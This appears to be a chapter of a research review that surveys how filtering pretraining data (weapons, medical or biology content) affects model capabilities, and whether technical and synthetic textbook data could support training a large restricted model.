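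Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model's lead over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on prose, code and general exam questions did not drop significantly. Mathematics scores were noisier, falling under some filter settings and rising under others. When the filter was too aggressive, it mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. This is weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance*, because a filter that lowers accuracy on its target subject by only 2.9 points is unlikely to do much harm elsewhere.

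Both teams kept the total amount of training the same, so these are fixed-budget comparisons, like the removal of code or mathematics.

### Whole documents or single tokens?

A web page about hydroponic farming might mention *E. coli* and salmonella in one sentence and discuss water pumps in the rest. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole page. A token filter keeps the page but stops the model from learning to predict the medical words. It can also replace those words with a placeholder so the model never sees them.

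Rathi and Radford compared document filtering with token filtering on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Their document filter marked 18% of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. It also missed many medical tokens on other pages, since about 77% of all pages contained at least one. Token filtering with placeholders produced the 7,000-fold slowdown in medicine, while document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold.

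The researchers also varied the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50%, using models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less. In their largest models, it slightly lowered scores on biology exam questions and had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tests both kinds of filter on the same collection at four model sizes. The table shows how much each filter changed the loss, compared with a model trained on the unfiltered collection. For the exam questions, this is the loss on the text of the correct answer. The last column is the biology figure divided by the medical one.

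| Parameters | Filter (share removed) | General web text | Biology questions | Medical questions | Biology ÷ medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Documents (20%) | −0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 | 35% |
| 113 million | Tokens (15%) | +0.02 | +0.80 | +2.39 | 33% |
| 224 million | Documents (20%) | −0.02 | +0.30 | +1.24 | 24% |
| 224 million | Tokens (15%) | +0.03 | +0.61 | +2.47 | 25% |
| 521 million | Documents (20%) | −0.02 | +0.40 | +1.37 | 29% |
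| 521 million | Tokens (15%) | +0.03 | +0.72 | +2.61 | 28% |
| 1,030 million | Documents (20%) | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 35% |
| 1,030 million | Tokens (20%) | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 33% |

Filtering harmed performance in biology a quarter to a third as much as in medicine, with either filter. By this measure, the token filter looks stronger than the document filter but not more precise. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, because a document filter strict enough to do the same damage to medicine might have harmed biology more than the token filter did.

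Filtering hardly affected performance on general web text. The document filter even improved it slightly, presumably because the model trained on other pages in place of the medical ones.

### Turning a loss into lost computation

It is hard to tell whether an increase of 0.44 in the loss is serious, so some teams convert such figures into computation. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, start by recording an unfiltered model's loss on a subject throughout its training. They fit a smooth curve *L*(*s*) to these losses, where *s* is the number of training steps. The inverse, *L*⁻¹, gives the step at which the unfiltered model reached a particular loss. They then define

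compute ratio = *L*⁻¹(filtered model's loss) / *L*⁻¹(unfiltered model's final loss).

The experiment used 26-million-parameter models trained on children's stories about 48 topics. One model trained without stories about deadlines and some other topics, and its compute ratio on deadline stories was 0.65. If the unfiltered model had trained for 10,000 steps, the filtered one would have predicted deadline stories only as well as the unfiltered one did at step 6,500. On the 44 topics that every model kept, the filtered models had a ratio of about 0.96, so removing the other topics had the same effect as training with about 4% less compute. Some of that 4% may just be due to shorter training, because one pass through fewer stories takes fewer steps.

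Rathi and Radford's slowdown uses the same idea, but they draw their curve through finished models of different sizes. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which brings the loss down, so a model halfway through a long run tends to be worse than one that finished a run half as long. A curve from a single run therefore tends to make the cost of filtering look smaller, sometimes by a lot.

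### Which subjects suffer?

The clearest comparison of the effects on near and distant subjects is in *Beyond Data Filtering*, by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025). They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia with and without its biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The model trained without biology was slightly better at predicting articles on culture, geography, history and society, but worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, even though those articles were still in its training data.

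The study's main purpose was to test an alternative to filtering that builds on *Gradient Routing*, a method from 2024. The model trains on everything, but training on the biology articles adjusts only a small set of weights. In each layer, these belong to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units. After training, the team sets those weights to zero, which removes most of what the model learned about biology. The method slowed learning of general subjects by the equivalent of 5% to 6% of the computation, more than plain filtering did, but it removed biology more thoroughly for the same performance on related subjects.

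Roland and colleagues used a similar method, with a removable module for each subject. In models with 800 million parameters, they set aside virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Together, these subjects had about 1% as many tokens as the rest of the corpus. With the modules removed, the models did nearly as well on the remaining web text, code and scientific papers as a model trained on everything.

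In protein models, filtering does even less damage outside the removed subject. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering changed the loss on other proteins by at most 0.008, compared with a gap of around 0.4 on viral proteins at 650 million parameters. At 3 billion parameters, it made the model slightly better at predicting which parts of a non-viral protein touch. But the team tested non-viral proteins in general, so they could have missed damage confined to the closest relatives of viral proteins.

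### Does filtering become more precise in larger models?

Filtering becomes more selective as models grow, mostly because it does more damage to the removed subject. As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered ones improved by 0.196 at ranking the effects of mutations in viral proteins (on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking), while the filtered ones improved by only 0.071. On other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. Roland and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As those models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others.

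Closely related subjects show less sign of recovering in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi found that filtering out medical documents damaged biology about as much at a billion parameters as at 113 million. Their own method also uses some of the filtered documents to make the model periodically worse at medicine. With this method, the damage to biology fell from 26% of the damage to medicine in the smallest model to 14% in the largest, although they used a gentler setting for the largest. Larger models may keep related subjects more separate internally, which would make it easier to suppress one without the other. Filtering alone doesn't seem to benefit from this.

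For a restricted model, the persistent damage to biology matters more than the growing damage to medicine, because the developer has chosen to give up the removed subjects. The risk is that a science the developer wants to keep depends on one of them.

### How far do these results extrapolate?

Filtering out a subject seems to do more damage to closely related subjects than to distant ones. If so, a developer could drop most conversation and entertainment with little harm to the model's mathematics, and would mainly need to be careful with borderline subjects such as psychology, economics and medicine. Celebrity news, for example, is much further from algebra than medicine is from biology.

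But we can't estimate the harm from removing many subjects by adding up the harm from removing each one. Suppose that any one of ten subjects is enough to teach a model English. Removing one would do no harm, but removing all ten would leave the model unable to learn English. Every model in these experiments still had plenty of ordinary text from which to learn grammar and how to follow an argument or understand a question. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model could make sense of a biology abstract because it had learned to read from the rest of its training data. The experiments therefore mostly measure the loss of facts rather than the loss of skills, which are the main reason to include general text.

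Losing such skills is less of a worry when the training data still includes textbooks and papers. Rathi and Radford came closest to testing heavier removal when they compared filters of varying strictness. Stricter filters also raised the loss on the subjects they wanted to keep, but the researchers removed at most half of the tokens and selected them for their medical content.

No published study seems to have removed social, psychological and conversational text from a general corpus and then measured performance in mathematics or science. Rathi and Radford deliberately kept text on psychology, psychiatry and childcare in their training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a filter that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, but it targets text about AI, including science fiction about evil computers, and would leave in most writing about people.

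Three studies that removed one data source at a time come closer. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) removed sources from the Pile, a mixed corpus, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the rest, and tested how well they answered questions from several fields. The figures below are changes in score relative to a model trained on the whole corpus.

| Source removed | Share of corpus | Biomedical questions | Academic questions |
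|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 1% | +0.1 | +3.5 |
| Books | 7% | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Academic papers | 13% | −0.9 | +2.2 |
| PubMed | 15% | −5.8 | −1.5 |
| Common Crawl web pages | 27% | −4.6 | −5.9 |

Removing the social text did no visible harm, but it was only 1% of the corpus. Removing web pages hurt biomedical answers almost as much as removing PubMed did. This is some evidence that general text helps, but the web pages were a much larger share of the data and must have included some medicine. The scores are also noisy, since removing academic papers apparently improved answers to academic questions. None of the question sets was in mathematics.

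*Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) reports mathematics scores, but for a trained model made to forget one source at a time. The model solved 2.46% of the MATH competition problems after forgetting books, 2.5% after economics, 2.26% after the programming language C, and 2.96% after C++. These scores are weak evidence of what books contribute, because the model failed about 97% of the problems whichever source it forgot.

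The strongest result in favour of broad text comes from *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), a study of small reasoning models. Removing FineWeb-Edu hurt performance across code, mathematics and general knowledge more than removing any other source. Wikipedia contributed little to code or mathematics. *MobileLLM-R1* attributes the effect to the breadth of FineWeb-Edu, which it suggests connects different fields. But FineWeb-Edu consists of educational pages, almost a fifth of them medical by Rathi and Radford's count, so losing the science content may have mattered more than losing the breadth. Removing only the pages about people from FineWeb-Edu, and keeping the science, would help to separate the two explanations.

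## Is there enough mathematical, scientific and code data to train a large model?

Open collections hold between 1 and 2 trillion distinct tokens of technical prose and code. By the usual rule of thumb, a developer who trained on them four times could support a model with about 300 billion parameters. That is a large model, but it would train on only a third as many tokens as Qwen2.5 and use far less computation than today's leading models probably do. The code without the prose would support a much smaller model, and formal proofs alone would barely support any model.

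### What the open collections hold

Mathematics makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl, so even the best collections of mathematical web pages are small. Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) assembled 133 billion tokens in *Nemotron-CC-Math*, including 52 billion of higher quality. They took page addresses from four earlier collections, among them MegaMath and FineMath, and extracted the text again because earlier tools had often dropped or garbled the equations. Adding up the sizes of these collections would therefore count many pages several times.

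Two training reports give figures for other kinds of data. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists the sources for a family of small models that classify and retrieve text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources for Soofi S, a general model with about 30 billion parameters.

| Collection | Published | Tokens | What to watch for |
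|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMath-Web | 2025 | 264 billion | Loosely filtered |
| Nemotron-CC-Math | 2025 | 133 billion | Shares pages with MegaMath and FineMath |
| FineMath, larger version | 2025 | 34 billion | Shares pages with Nemotron-CC-Math |
| Nemotron code from public repositories | 2025 | 305 billion | Two releases, which may overlap |
| Nemotron code from web pages | 2025 | 428 billion | Includes tutorials and discussions |
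| Stack-Edu (code) | 2025 | 120 billion | Probably overlaps with other repository code |
| peS2o (scientific papers) | 2023 | 61 billion | May overlap with the PDFs |
| FinePDFs, English | 2025 | 1,191 billion | Covers all subjects |
| FinePDFs-Edu, English | 2025 | 142 billion | Educational PDFs, not all technical |

The counts are approximate, partly because different tokenizers split the same text differently. The repository code includes only files with permissive licences, so a developer willing to use all public code would have more. There is probably more scientific text too, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory trained Intern-S1 on over 2.5 trillion tokens of it.

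A larger collection of mathematical text is not necessarily better. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues continued training an 8-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, about 90 billion of them mathematical. The model solved 44.2% of MATH problems when trained on their collection and 31.6% when trained on MegaMath-Web, which is twice the size. But both collections hold more mathematical tokens than each run used, so the test compared their quality and did not measure the benefit of having more text. A developer who had used up the higher-quality text might still want the rest.

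Formal proofs are far scarcer. Lean's main library has more than 255,000 of them. The Lean code that Kripner and Straka collected from GitHub totals 64 million tokens, about 1/2,000 the size of Nemotron-CC-Math.

Biological sequences are plentiful. ESM3 trained on 2.78 billion proteins, which is over 800 billion amino acids if the average protein has 300. The larger version of Evo 2 trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. But a developer can't count these letters as if they were text tokens. A text token is one of tens of thousands of possibilities, while a DNA letter is one of four, so random guessing gives a loss of only ln 4, or about 1.4. The skills don't seem to carry over easily either. In Tu's tests, prose about proteins seemed to do little for sequence prediction, and there is little reason to expect training on genomes to improve a model's algebra.

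### How much data does a model need?

The usual rule comes from work that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, give its formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* fresh tokens:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *E* is the part of the text that no model could predict, the second term is the cost of a model that is too small, and the third is the cost of too little data. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Training takes about 6*ND* operations: two per parameter per token to make a prediction, and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when

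α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β,

because at that point a 1% larger model and 1% more data would reduce the loss equally. If α and β are similar, model size and data should grow in proportion. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, give the recommended ratio as 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting *N* = *D*/20 into 6*ND* gives 0.3*D*² operations, so twice the data supports a model twice as large and four times the computation.

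Most developers now train on far more data than this. The rule minimizes the cost of training, but a smaller model is cheaper to run, so training one for longer can save money overall. Kim and colleagues mention ratios as high as 2,000 tokens per parameter. NVIDIA (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, or about 1,700 per parameter.

Code may also need more training tokens per parameter than prose does. Luo and colleagues found that 150 tokens per parameter worked best, and at that ratio the same supply of code would support a model less than a seventh as large.

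### How much is repetition worth?

A developer who runs out of fresh data can use the same data again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters four times on 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion tokens. They described the value of repeated data as

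effective tokens = *U* × (1 + *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))),

where *U* is the number of distinct tokens and *R* is the number of passes after the first. The constant *R*\* sets how quickly the value fades. They found useful gains up to around 16 passes, so *R*\* is about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 passes over fresh data, and 16 are worth 10.5. Even endless repetition would be worth only 16.

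The formula can't describe overfitting, because in it another pass never does any harm. Lovelace and colleagues instead add a penalty to the loss, which in its simplest form is

*P* × *R* × *N*/*U*,

where *P* is a constant. Repetition therefore hurts most when a model is large compared with its supply of distinct data. They tested this with 500 million tokens of web text, training whichever model each formula recommended for a given amount of computation. When they doubled the computation, the model recommended by the 2023 formula got worse, with perplexity rising from 18.65 to 19.34. Their own recommendation improved from 18.48 to 17.73. At the larger budget, it called for 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, while the older formula called for 950 million parameters and seven passes.

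This warning applies less to a large restricted model. The 2.2-billion-parameter model had more than four parameters for every distinct token, while a model that follows the 20-to-1 rule with four passes has one for every five. Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter model had almost exactly that ratio, so the 0.5% figure is more relevant, provided it holds at larger scale.

*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for scaling up. The researchers repeated data from one domain up to seven times and filled the rest of the training budget with fresh web pages. Loss on new mathematical text was lowest at around five passes, while code, medical text and Wikipedia did best with fewer. Larger models tolerated slightly more repetition when the training data grew in proportion to model size. Earlier studies found the opposite,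 but they usually kept the amount of data fixed as the models grew. A restricted model would have no general web pages to dilute the repeated text, so it may tolerate a little less repetition than the models in this study.

Developers already repeat data about this much. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes models trained on four passes through about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text. For the main stage of training Soofi S, Droste and colleagues planned three passes through most human-written code and four through mathematics. They list the best 52 billion tokens of Nemotron-CC-Math separately from the full 133 billion, so unless they removed the overlap, the model trained on those 52 billion tokens about nine times in total. AlphaProof's network made about 50 passes through its pretraining data, though it had only 3 billion parameters.

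### Can extra computation replace missing data?

Standard training settings assume that fresh data is plentiful. Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could do with only 200 million tokens and unlimited computation. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters overfitted and did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and so discourages memorization. The largest models did best with more than 30 times the usual weight decay. With this change, larger models again did better than smaller ones, and 8 to 16 passes over the data worked best.

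Kim and colleagues then trained several models on the same data and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than their estimate for a single model of unlimited size. They estimate that standard training would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best result achievable by combining all these methods. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but they trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit.

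They also tried ensembling and repetition in continued pretraining on mathematical web pages, which is closer to what a restricted model would need. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat a single model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion, and they estimate that this reduces the data needed by a factor of 17.5. However, the models had already been pretrained, so the result doesn't show that 4 billion tokens of mathematics would be as effective for training a model from scratch.

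More recent work has refined these methods:

- Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, worked out how to adjust weight decay and the learning rate as models and repetition grow. With 100 million tokens of web text, the earlier recipe reached its best loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations and then got worse. Theirs reached 3.27 with the same computation and kept improving, to below 3.20 with ten times as much.
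- Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, randomly hid some of the input during part of the training. They estimate that this was worth about 1.3 times as much distinct data, on top of strong weight decay. It also lowered the loss on code at all five model sizes they tried.

Another proposal, from *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), was to use diffusion models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Xu and colleagues found that most of the advantage came from weak training settings in the comparison. With standard weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 against 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model did slightly better, at 3.42 against 3.48.

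These results don't justify multiplying the world's technical data by five. Kim and colleagues' main experiments used 200 million tokens, and 1.5 trillion is 7,500 times as many. Their projections suggest that the saving would persist with more data, but nobody has tested it near that scale. The methods also need a lot of extra computation, which a developer training a very large model may not have. Still, the results suggest that four passes is a cautious assumption.

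### How large a model would the supply support?

A developer who keeps technical prose (degree 1) would have about 930 billion tokens from Nemotron-CC-Math, the repository code, the code from web pages and the scientific papers. Adding only the educational PDFs would bring the total to 1.1 trillion, and adding all the English PDFs would bring it to 2.1 trillion. If about half of the English PDFs are technical, which is a guess, adding just those would bring it to 1.5 trillion.

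Four passes through 1.5 trillion tokens give 6 trillion training tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 300 billion parameters, which takes 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10¹²), or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, operations. The results are very different for narrower choices of data.

| Data kept | Distinct tokens | Four passes | Parameters | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical prose and code (degree 1) | 1.5 trillion | 6 trillion | 300 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
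| Repository code and formal proofs (degree 2) | 305 billion | 1.2 trillion | 61 billion | 4.5 × 10²³ |
| Mathematical web pages only | 133 billion | 530 billion | 27 billion | 8.5 × 10²² |
| Lean code only | 64 million | 256 million | 13 million | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

The estimate for degree 1 ranges from about 210 to 420 billion parameters, depending on how many of the PDFs count as technical. Using Luo and colleagues' ratio of 150 tokens per parameter would reduce the estimate for degree 2 from 61 billion parameters to about 8 billion. Removing comments from the code would reduce it further.

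Without human-written data (degree 3), the supply of text has no fixed limit, because a program can generate as many puzzles or geometry problems as the developer wants. Making them varied enough to be worth learning from is difficult. Evo 2's 9.3 trillion letters of DNA would in principle support a very large model, although Hoffmann's ratio comes from text and may be wrong for genomes.

Allowing data written by general models (degree 4) would add a lot. Droste and colleagues list 588 billion tokens of model-written code alongside 733 billion written by people. A strict ban on such data would also exclude Nemotron-CC-Math in its current form, because Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues cleaned up its pages with Phi-4, a general model from Microsoft.

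The degree 1 model would train on a third as many tokens as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but it would be four times larger, so it would use more computation than the roughly 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations Qwen2.5 took. A developer who wants a small model that is cheap to run would instead need about 13 passes over the same supply to match the 20 trillion tokens used to train NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model. By the 2023 formula, those passes are worth about 14 trillion fresh tokens, a noticeable but not severe shortfall.

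The technical data falls much further short of what the leading models need. Their developers seldom publish the size of a training run, but Meta reported in 2024 that its largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that computation for pretraining grows fourfold each year. Two years of such growth from Llama 3.1 would give about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 50 times the total for the degree 1 model. By the 20-to-1 rule, a run of that size needs 45 trillion tokens, or 30 passes through the technical data. The supply of web text grows by only about 3% a year, too slowly to make up the difference.

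Developers of general models are running short of data as well. Baron and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that training datasets would match the total stock of public human-written text in 2026. But general developers also train on the technical data, often for three or four passes, and fill the rest of their training budget with other text. A restricted developer can't replace the missing web pages with more mathematics and code, because general developers already train on most of what is available. For very large models, fixed-budget comparisons are therefore likely to understate how much the restriction reduces capability.

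### Does reinforcement learning loosen the limit?

Reinforcement learning reduces the need for text because the model trains on its own attempts. AlphaProof, for example, used only about 300,000 proof steps written by people.

The pretraining that has to come first may not need much data either. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, 4 billion tokens were enough for school mathematics. That is less than 1% of the supply of technical data, although more than half of their data was web text.

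Reinforcement learning is also a poor way to learn facts. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, even though a single attempt can run to thousands of tokens. A model might discover a new proof technique this way, but it would probably still need text to learn the boiling point of a compound or the name of a function in a software library.

The data limit therefore loosens most for formal proof, where human data is scarcest but a computer can check every answer. Programming also benefits, as long as there are good tests. Biology and chemistry benefit least, because checking an answer often means running an experiment. In these subjects, a restricted model would depend mainly on papers and textbooks, and the open collection of papers is less than half the size of Nemotron-CC-Math.

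## Do synthetic textbooks bring human data back in?

A developer who runs short of technical text can use a general model to generate more. The new text may contain only mathematics and code, and small models trained on such text have performed very well for their size. Developers can also keep most facts about people out of it. But the general model learned to write from the web, so a small model's good scores do not show that it could have performed as well without general text.

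### From a prompt to a training token

Developers prompt a general model for textbook chapters, have it rewrite existing documents, or have it produce problems with worked solutions. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rephrasing*, describe a system at Tencent that writes textbooks from existing documents. It covers 15,387 subjects, one of which is feedforward neural networks, a basic type of AI model. The system turns that subject into training data in six steps:

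1. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model, writes 14 statements about the subject, including one about how networks calculate their errors.
2. A keyword search for each statement finds 1,346 different documents in Tencent's pretraining corpus.
3. A program sorts passages from these documents into 40 groups by topic.
4. DeepSeek drafts 16 tables of contents, one for each combination of four audiences and four styles, and a quality check rejects one of them.
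5. For each section of a book, another general model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, receives ten passages and writes the text. The college textbook has 16 sections.
6. The system joins the sections into a book of 257,000 characters and splits it into tokens. The student model trains on the whole book as one document.

The system writes three versions of each book, drawing different passages for each, which gives 45 books on this subject and 686,000 in total. The passages vary because a model given the same request repeatedly tends to write nearly the same book.

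Rewriting is simpler. In one prompt from *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) told their generator to "Rewrite the document to create a mathematical word problem" and then give a step-by-step solution.

### From phi-1 to current practice

Microsoft's phi-1 made the approach famous. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained this 1.3-billion-parameter model on 6 billion tokens of filtered code and programming discussions, plus less than 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. After about eight passes over this data, or just over 50 billion tokens, they fine-tuned the model on 180 million tokens of exercises, also generated by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval and 55.5% of those in MBPP. On HumanEval, the 12-billion-parameter Codex had solved 28.8%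 and GPT-3.5 had solved 47%.

The textbooks probably weren't the main reason for phi-1's HumanEval score. In a version with 350 million parameters, filtering the code raised the score from 12.2% to 17.7%, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1%, or four more problems. In phi-1 itself, the exercises raised it from 29% to 51%. In each exercise, the model completes a function from its description, as in HumanEval, so part of that gain may come from practising the format. GPT-4, a general model, also influenced the choice of human-written code, because it rated the files that the team used to train its filter.

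The next model, phi-1.5, trained on synthetic text about common sense, daily activities and theory of mind (the ability to reason about what other people think), all of which a restricted model's training data is supposed to exclude. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that phi-1.5, which trained on no web pages, solved 40.2% of the school math problems in GSM8K by writing programs. A version trained only on filtered web pages solved less than 3%.

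Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) trained phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on about 10 trillion tokens (*Phi-4 Technical Report*). Synthetic text made up 40% of the mixture and rewritten web pages another 15%. The synthetic text contained only 290 billion distinct tokens, so the model was trained on it about 14 times.

The team still relied heavily on human writing as a starting point. It collected tens of millions of problems from websites and other datasets, and found human-written questions substantially more useful than synthetic ones. To select questions of suitable difficulty, the team had a model answer each one several times. It dropped questions as too easy if the answers all agreed, and as too hard or unclear if the answers had nothing in common. Many of the collected problems lacked accurate solutions, so the team used model-written solutions instead.

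Abdin and colleagues give one reason a model's solution might be better training material than a person's. People often write the final answer first, after working it out elsewhere, and a model can't learn to predict an answer that comes before the steps leading to it. A language model writes each token based on the previous ones, so its reasoning is easier for another model to learn.

Synthetic data is now routine. Droste and colleagues count 1,353.5 billion tokens of specialized, largely synthetic data in the main pool for Soofi S, or 5.9% of the pool. These tokens come from a single NVIDIA collection of about 271 billion tokens, counted five times. The collection includes synthetic mathematics, competition-style problems and encyclopedia material rewritten in the style of Wikipedia. The main training stage used about 87% of the pool, so the model probably saw somewhat fewer of these tokens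 in that stage.

### Is it better than the original text?

The answer depends on how the models are tested. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on web text, rewritten web text, model-written textbooks and mixtures of these. At equal training budgets, rewritten text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. But at large budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. The researchers measured loss on ordinary English and left out code and mathematics, so the poor result for textbooks is weak evidence about technical ability.

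Niklaus and colleagues used exam-style tests instead. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks, only one of which was in mathematics. Training on the original educational web pages gave an average of 11.82, and training on the best web collection they tried gave 13.77.

| Format of the rewritten pages | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
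|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Every synthetic format beat the original pages, though Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from text that looks more like the tests. Adding original text mainly restored everyday common sense and language understanding. The mathematical format hardly needed it, which is encouraging for a restricted model. However, the problems in that format came from general educational pages and so carried some of their content.

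Variety seems to matter more than polish in synthetic data. Only 68% of the mathematical samples generated by SmolLM2 had complete solutions, compared with all of Qwen3's. Models still learned more from SmolLM2's data, apparently because Qwen3 kept reusing the same opening and layout.

Tao and colleagues tested a smaller change in a larger model, which had 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. They replaced only the books, which made up 8% of a 200-billion-token mixture. The average over 28 benchmarks was 54.81 with human-written books, 54.73 with documents rewritten one by one, and 55.90 with the planned textbooks. When they split those textbooks into sections and treated each as a separate document, the average fell to 54.88, so most of the benefit came from keeping related material together.

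The planned textbooks raised the average science and mathematics score by 1.86 points, but more than half of the gain came from one test of graduate-level science, and the score on the MATH competition problems fell slightly. Each version was trained only once, so small differences could be chance.

### Who pays for the teacher?

A student model's token count doesn't include the computation used to train its teacher. Training phi-1 took about 6 × 1.3 billion parameters × 50 billion tokens, or 4 × 10²⁰ operations. OpenAI has not published how much text GPT-3.5, phi-1's teacher, trained on. If it trained on at least 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 did, training its 175 billion parameters took at least 3 × 10²³ operations, about 800 times as many as phi-1.

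Whether to count this as part of the student's training depends on who else uses the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary training with distillation, in which a student learns to imitate a teacher. Distillation was more efficient, up to a certain budget, if the teacher already existed or would have other uses. Ordinary training was better if a developer had to train a new teacher for a single student. These results are only a rough guide to synthetic textbooks, because the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than written text.

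In practice, developers often train several student models on one teacher model's output. Microsoft reused phi-4's synthetic data for a smaller model, according to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025). A developer who wants a restricted model today doesn't need to count the resources already used to train existing general models. But an estimate of general text's value has to include the teacher, because such a teacher would not exist without general text.

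BabyLM, a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, has rules for synthetic text. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), if a team uses another model to generate extra text, that model's training data counts towards the limit. But a team may have a large model write the original 100 million words without counting the large model's training data, because the organizers want to learn what kind of text models learn well from.

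### How much human knowledge comes with the text?

The phi-4 team trained a 13-billion-parameter model without any original web pages. The table compares this model with the team's previous one, phi-3-medium, which was trained on both web and synthetic text. TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

| Training data | MATH | HumanEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | +4.9 | +12.1 | −14.8 |
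| Half synthetic, half rewritten web pages | +8.1 | +13.3 | −7.7 |

Models learned problem-solving from the synthetic text much better than they learned facts. Rewritten web pages brought some of the facts back. The synthetic data was also newer than phi-3-medium's, so improvements to the data may explain part of the gain in mathematics. The same difference between problem-solving and facts appeared in a fixed-budget comparison of 7-billion-parameter models. Splitting most of the budget between synthetic text and filtered web pages, instead of giving it all to synthetic text, lowered the MATH score by 4.7 points and raised the TriviaQA score by 9.9.

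This is the best evidence that a filtered textbook can teach reasoning while leaving out most facts about people. Developers can also choose which subjects the textbooks cover. About a third of the subjects in Tencent's system belong to the humanities and social sciences, and a developer could drop them.

Synthetic textbooks may bring human data back in, because a general model's knowledge of people shapes even its technical writing. Tencent's system writes differently for high school students, college students, researchers and practitioners, which requires some idea of what each group already knows. One of phi-1's Python exercises is about guessing the letters of a word, as in hangman. The models that Hassid and colleagues trained from scratch picked up the chatty style of the general models that wrote their training solutions.

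A teacher model can also supply more of the content than its sources do. When Tao and colleagues withheld the source passages but kept the table of contents, their teacher model still wrote books that an AI judge scored at 9.21 out of 10, compared with 9.38 with the passages. A system that appears to condense human documents may therefore be drawing largely on what the teacher model learned in training, though an AI judge could easily miss factual errors.

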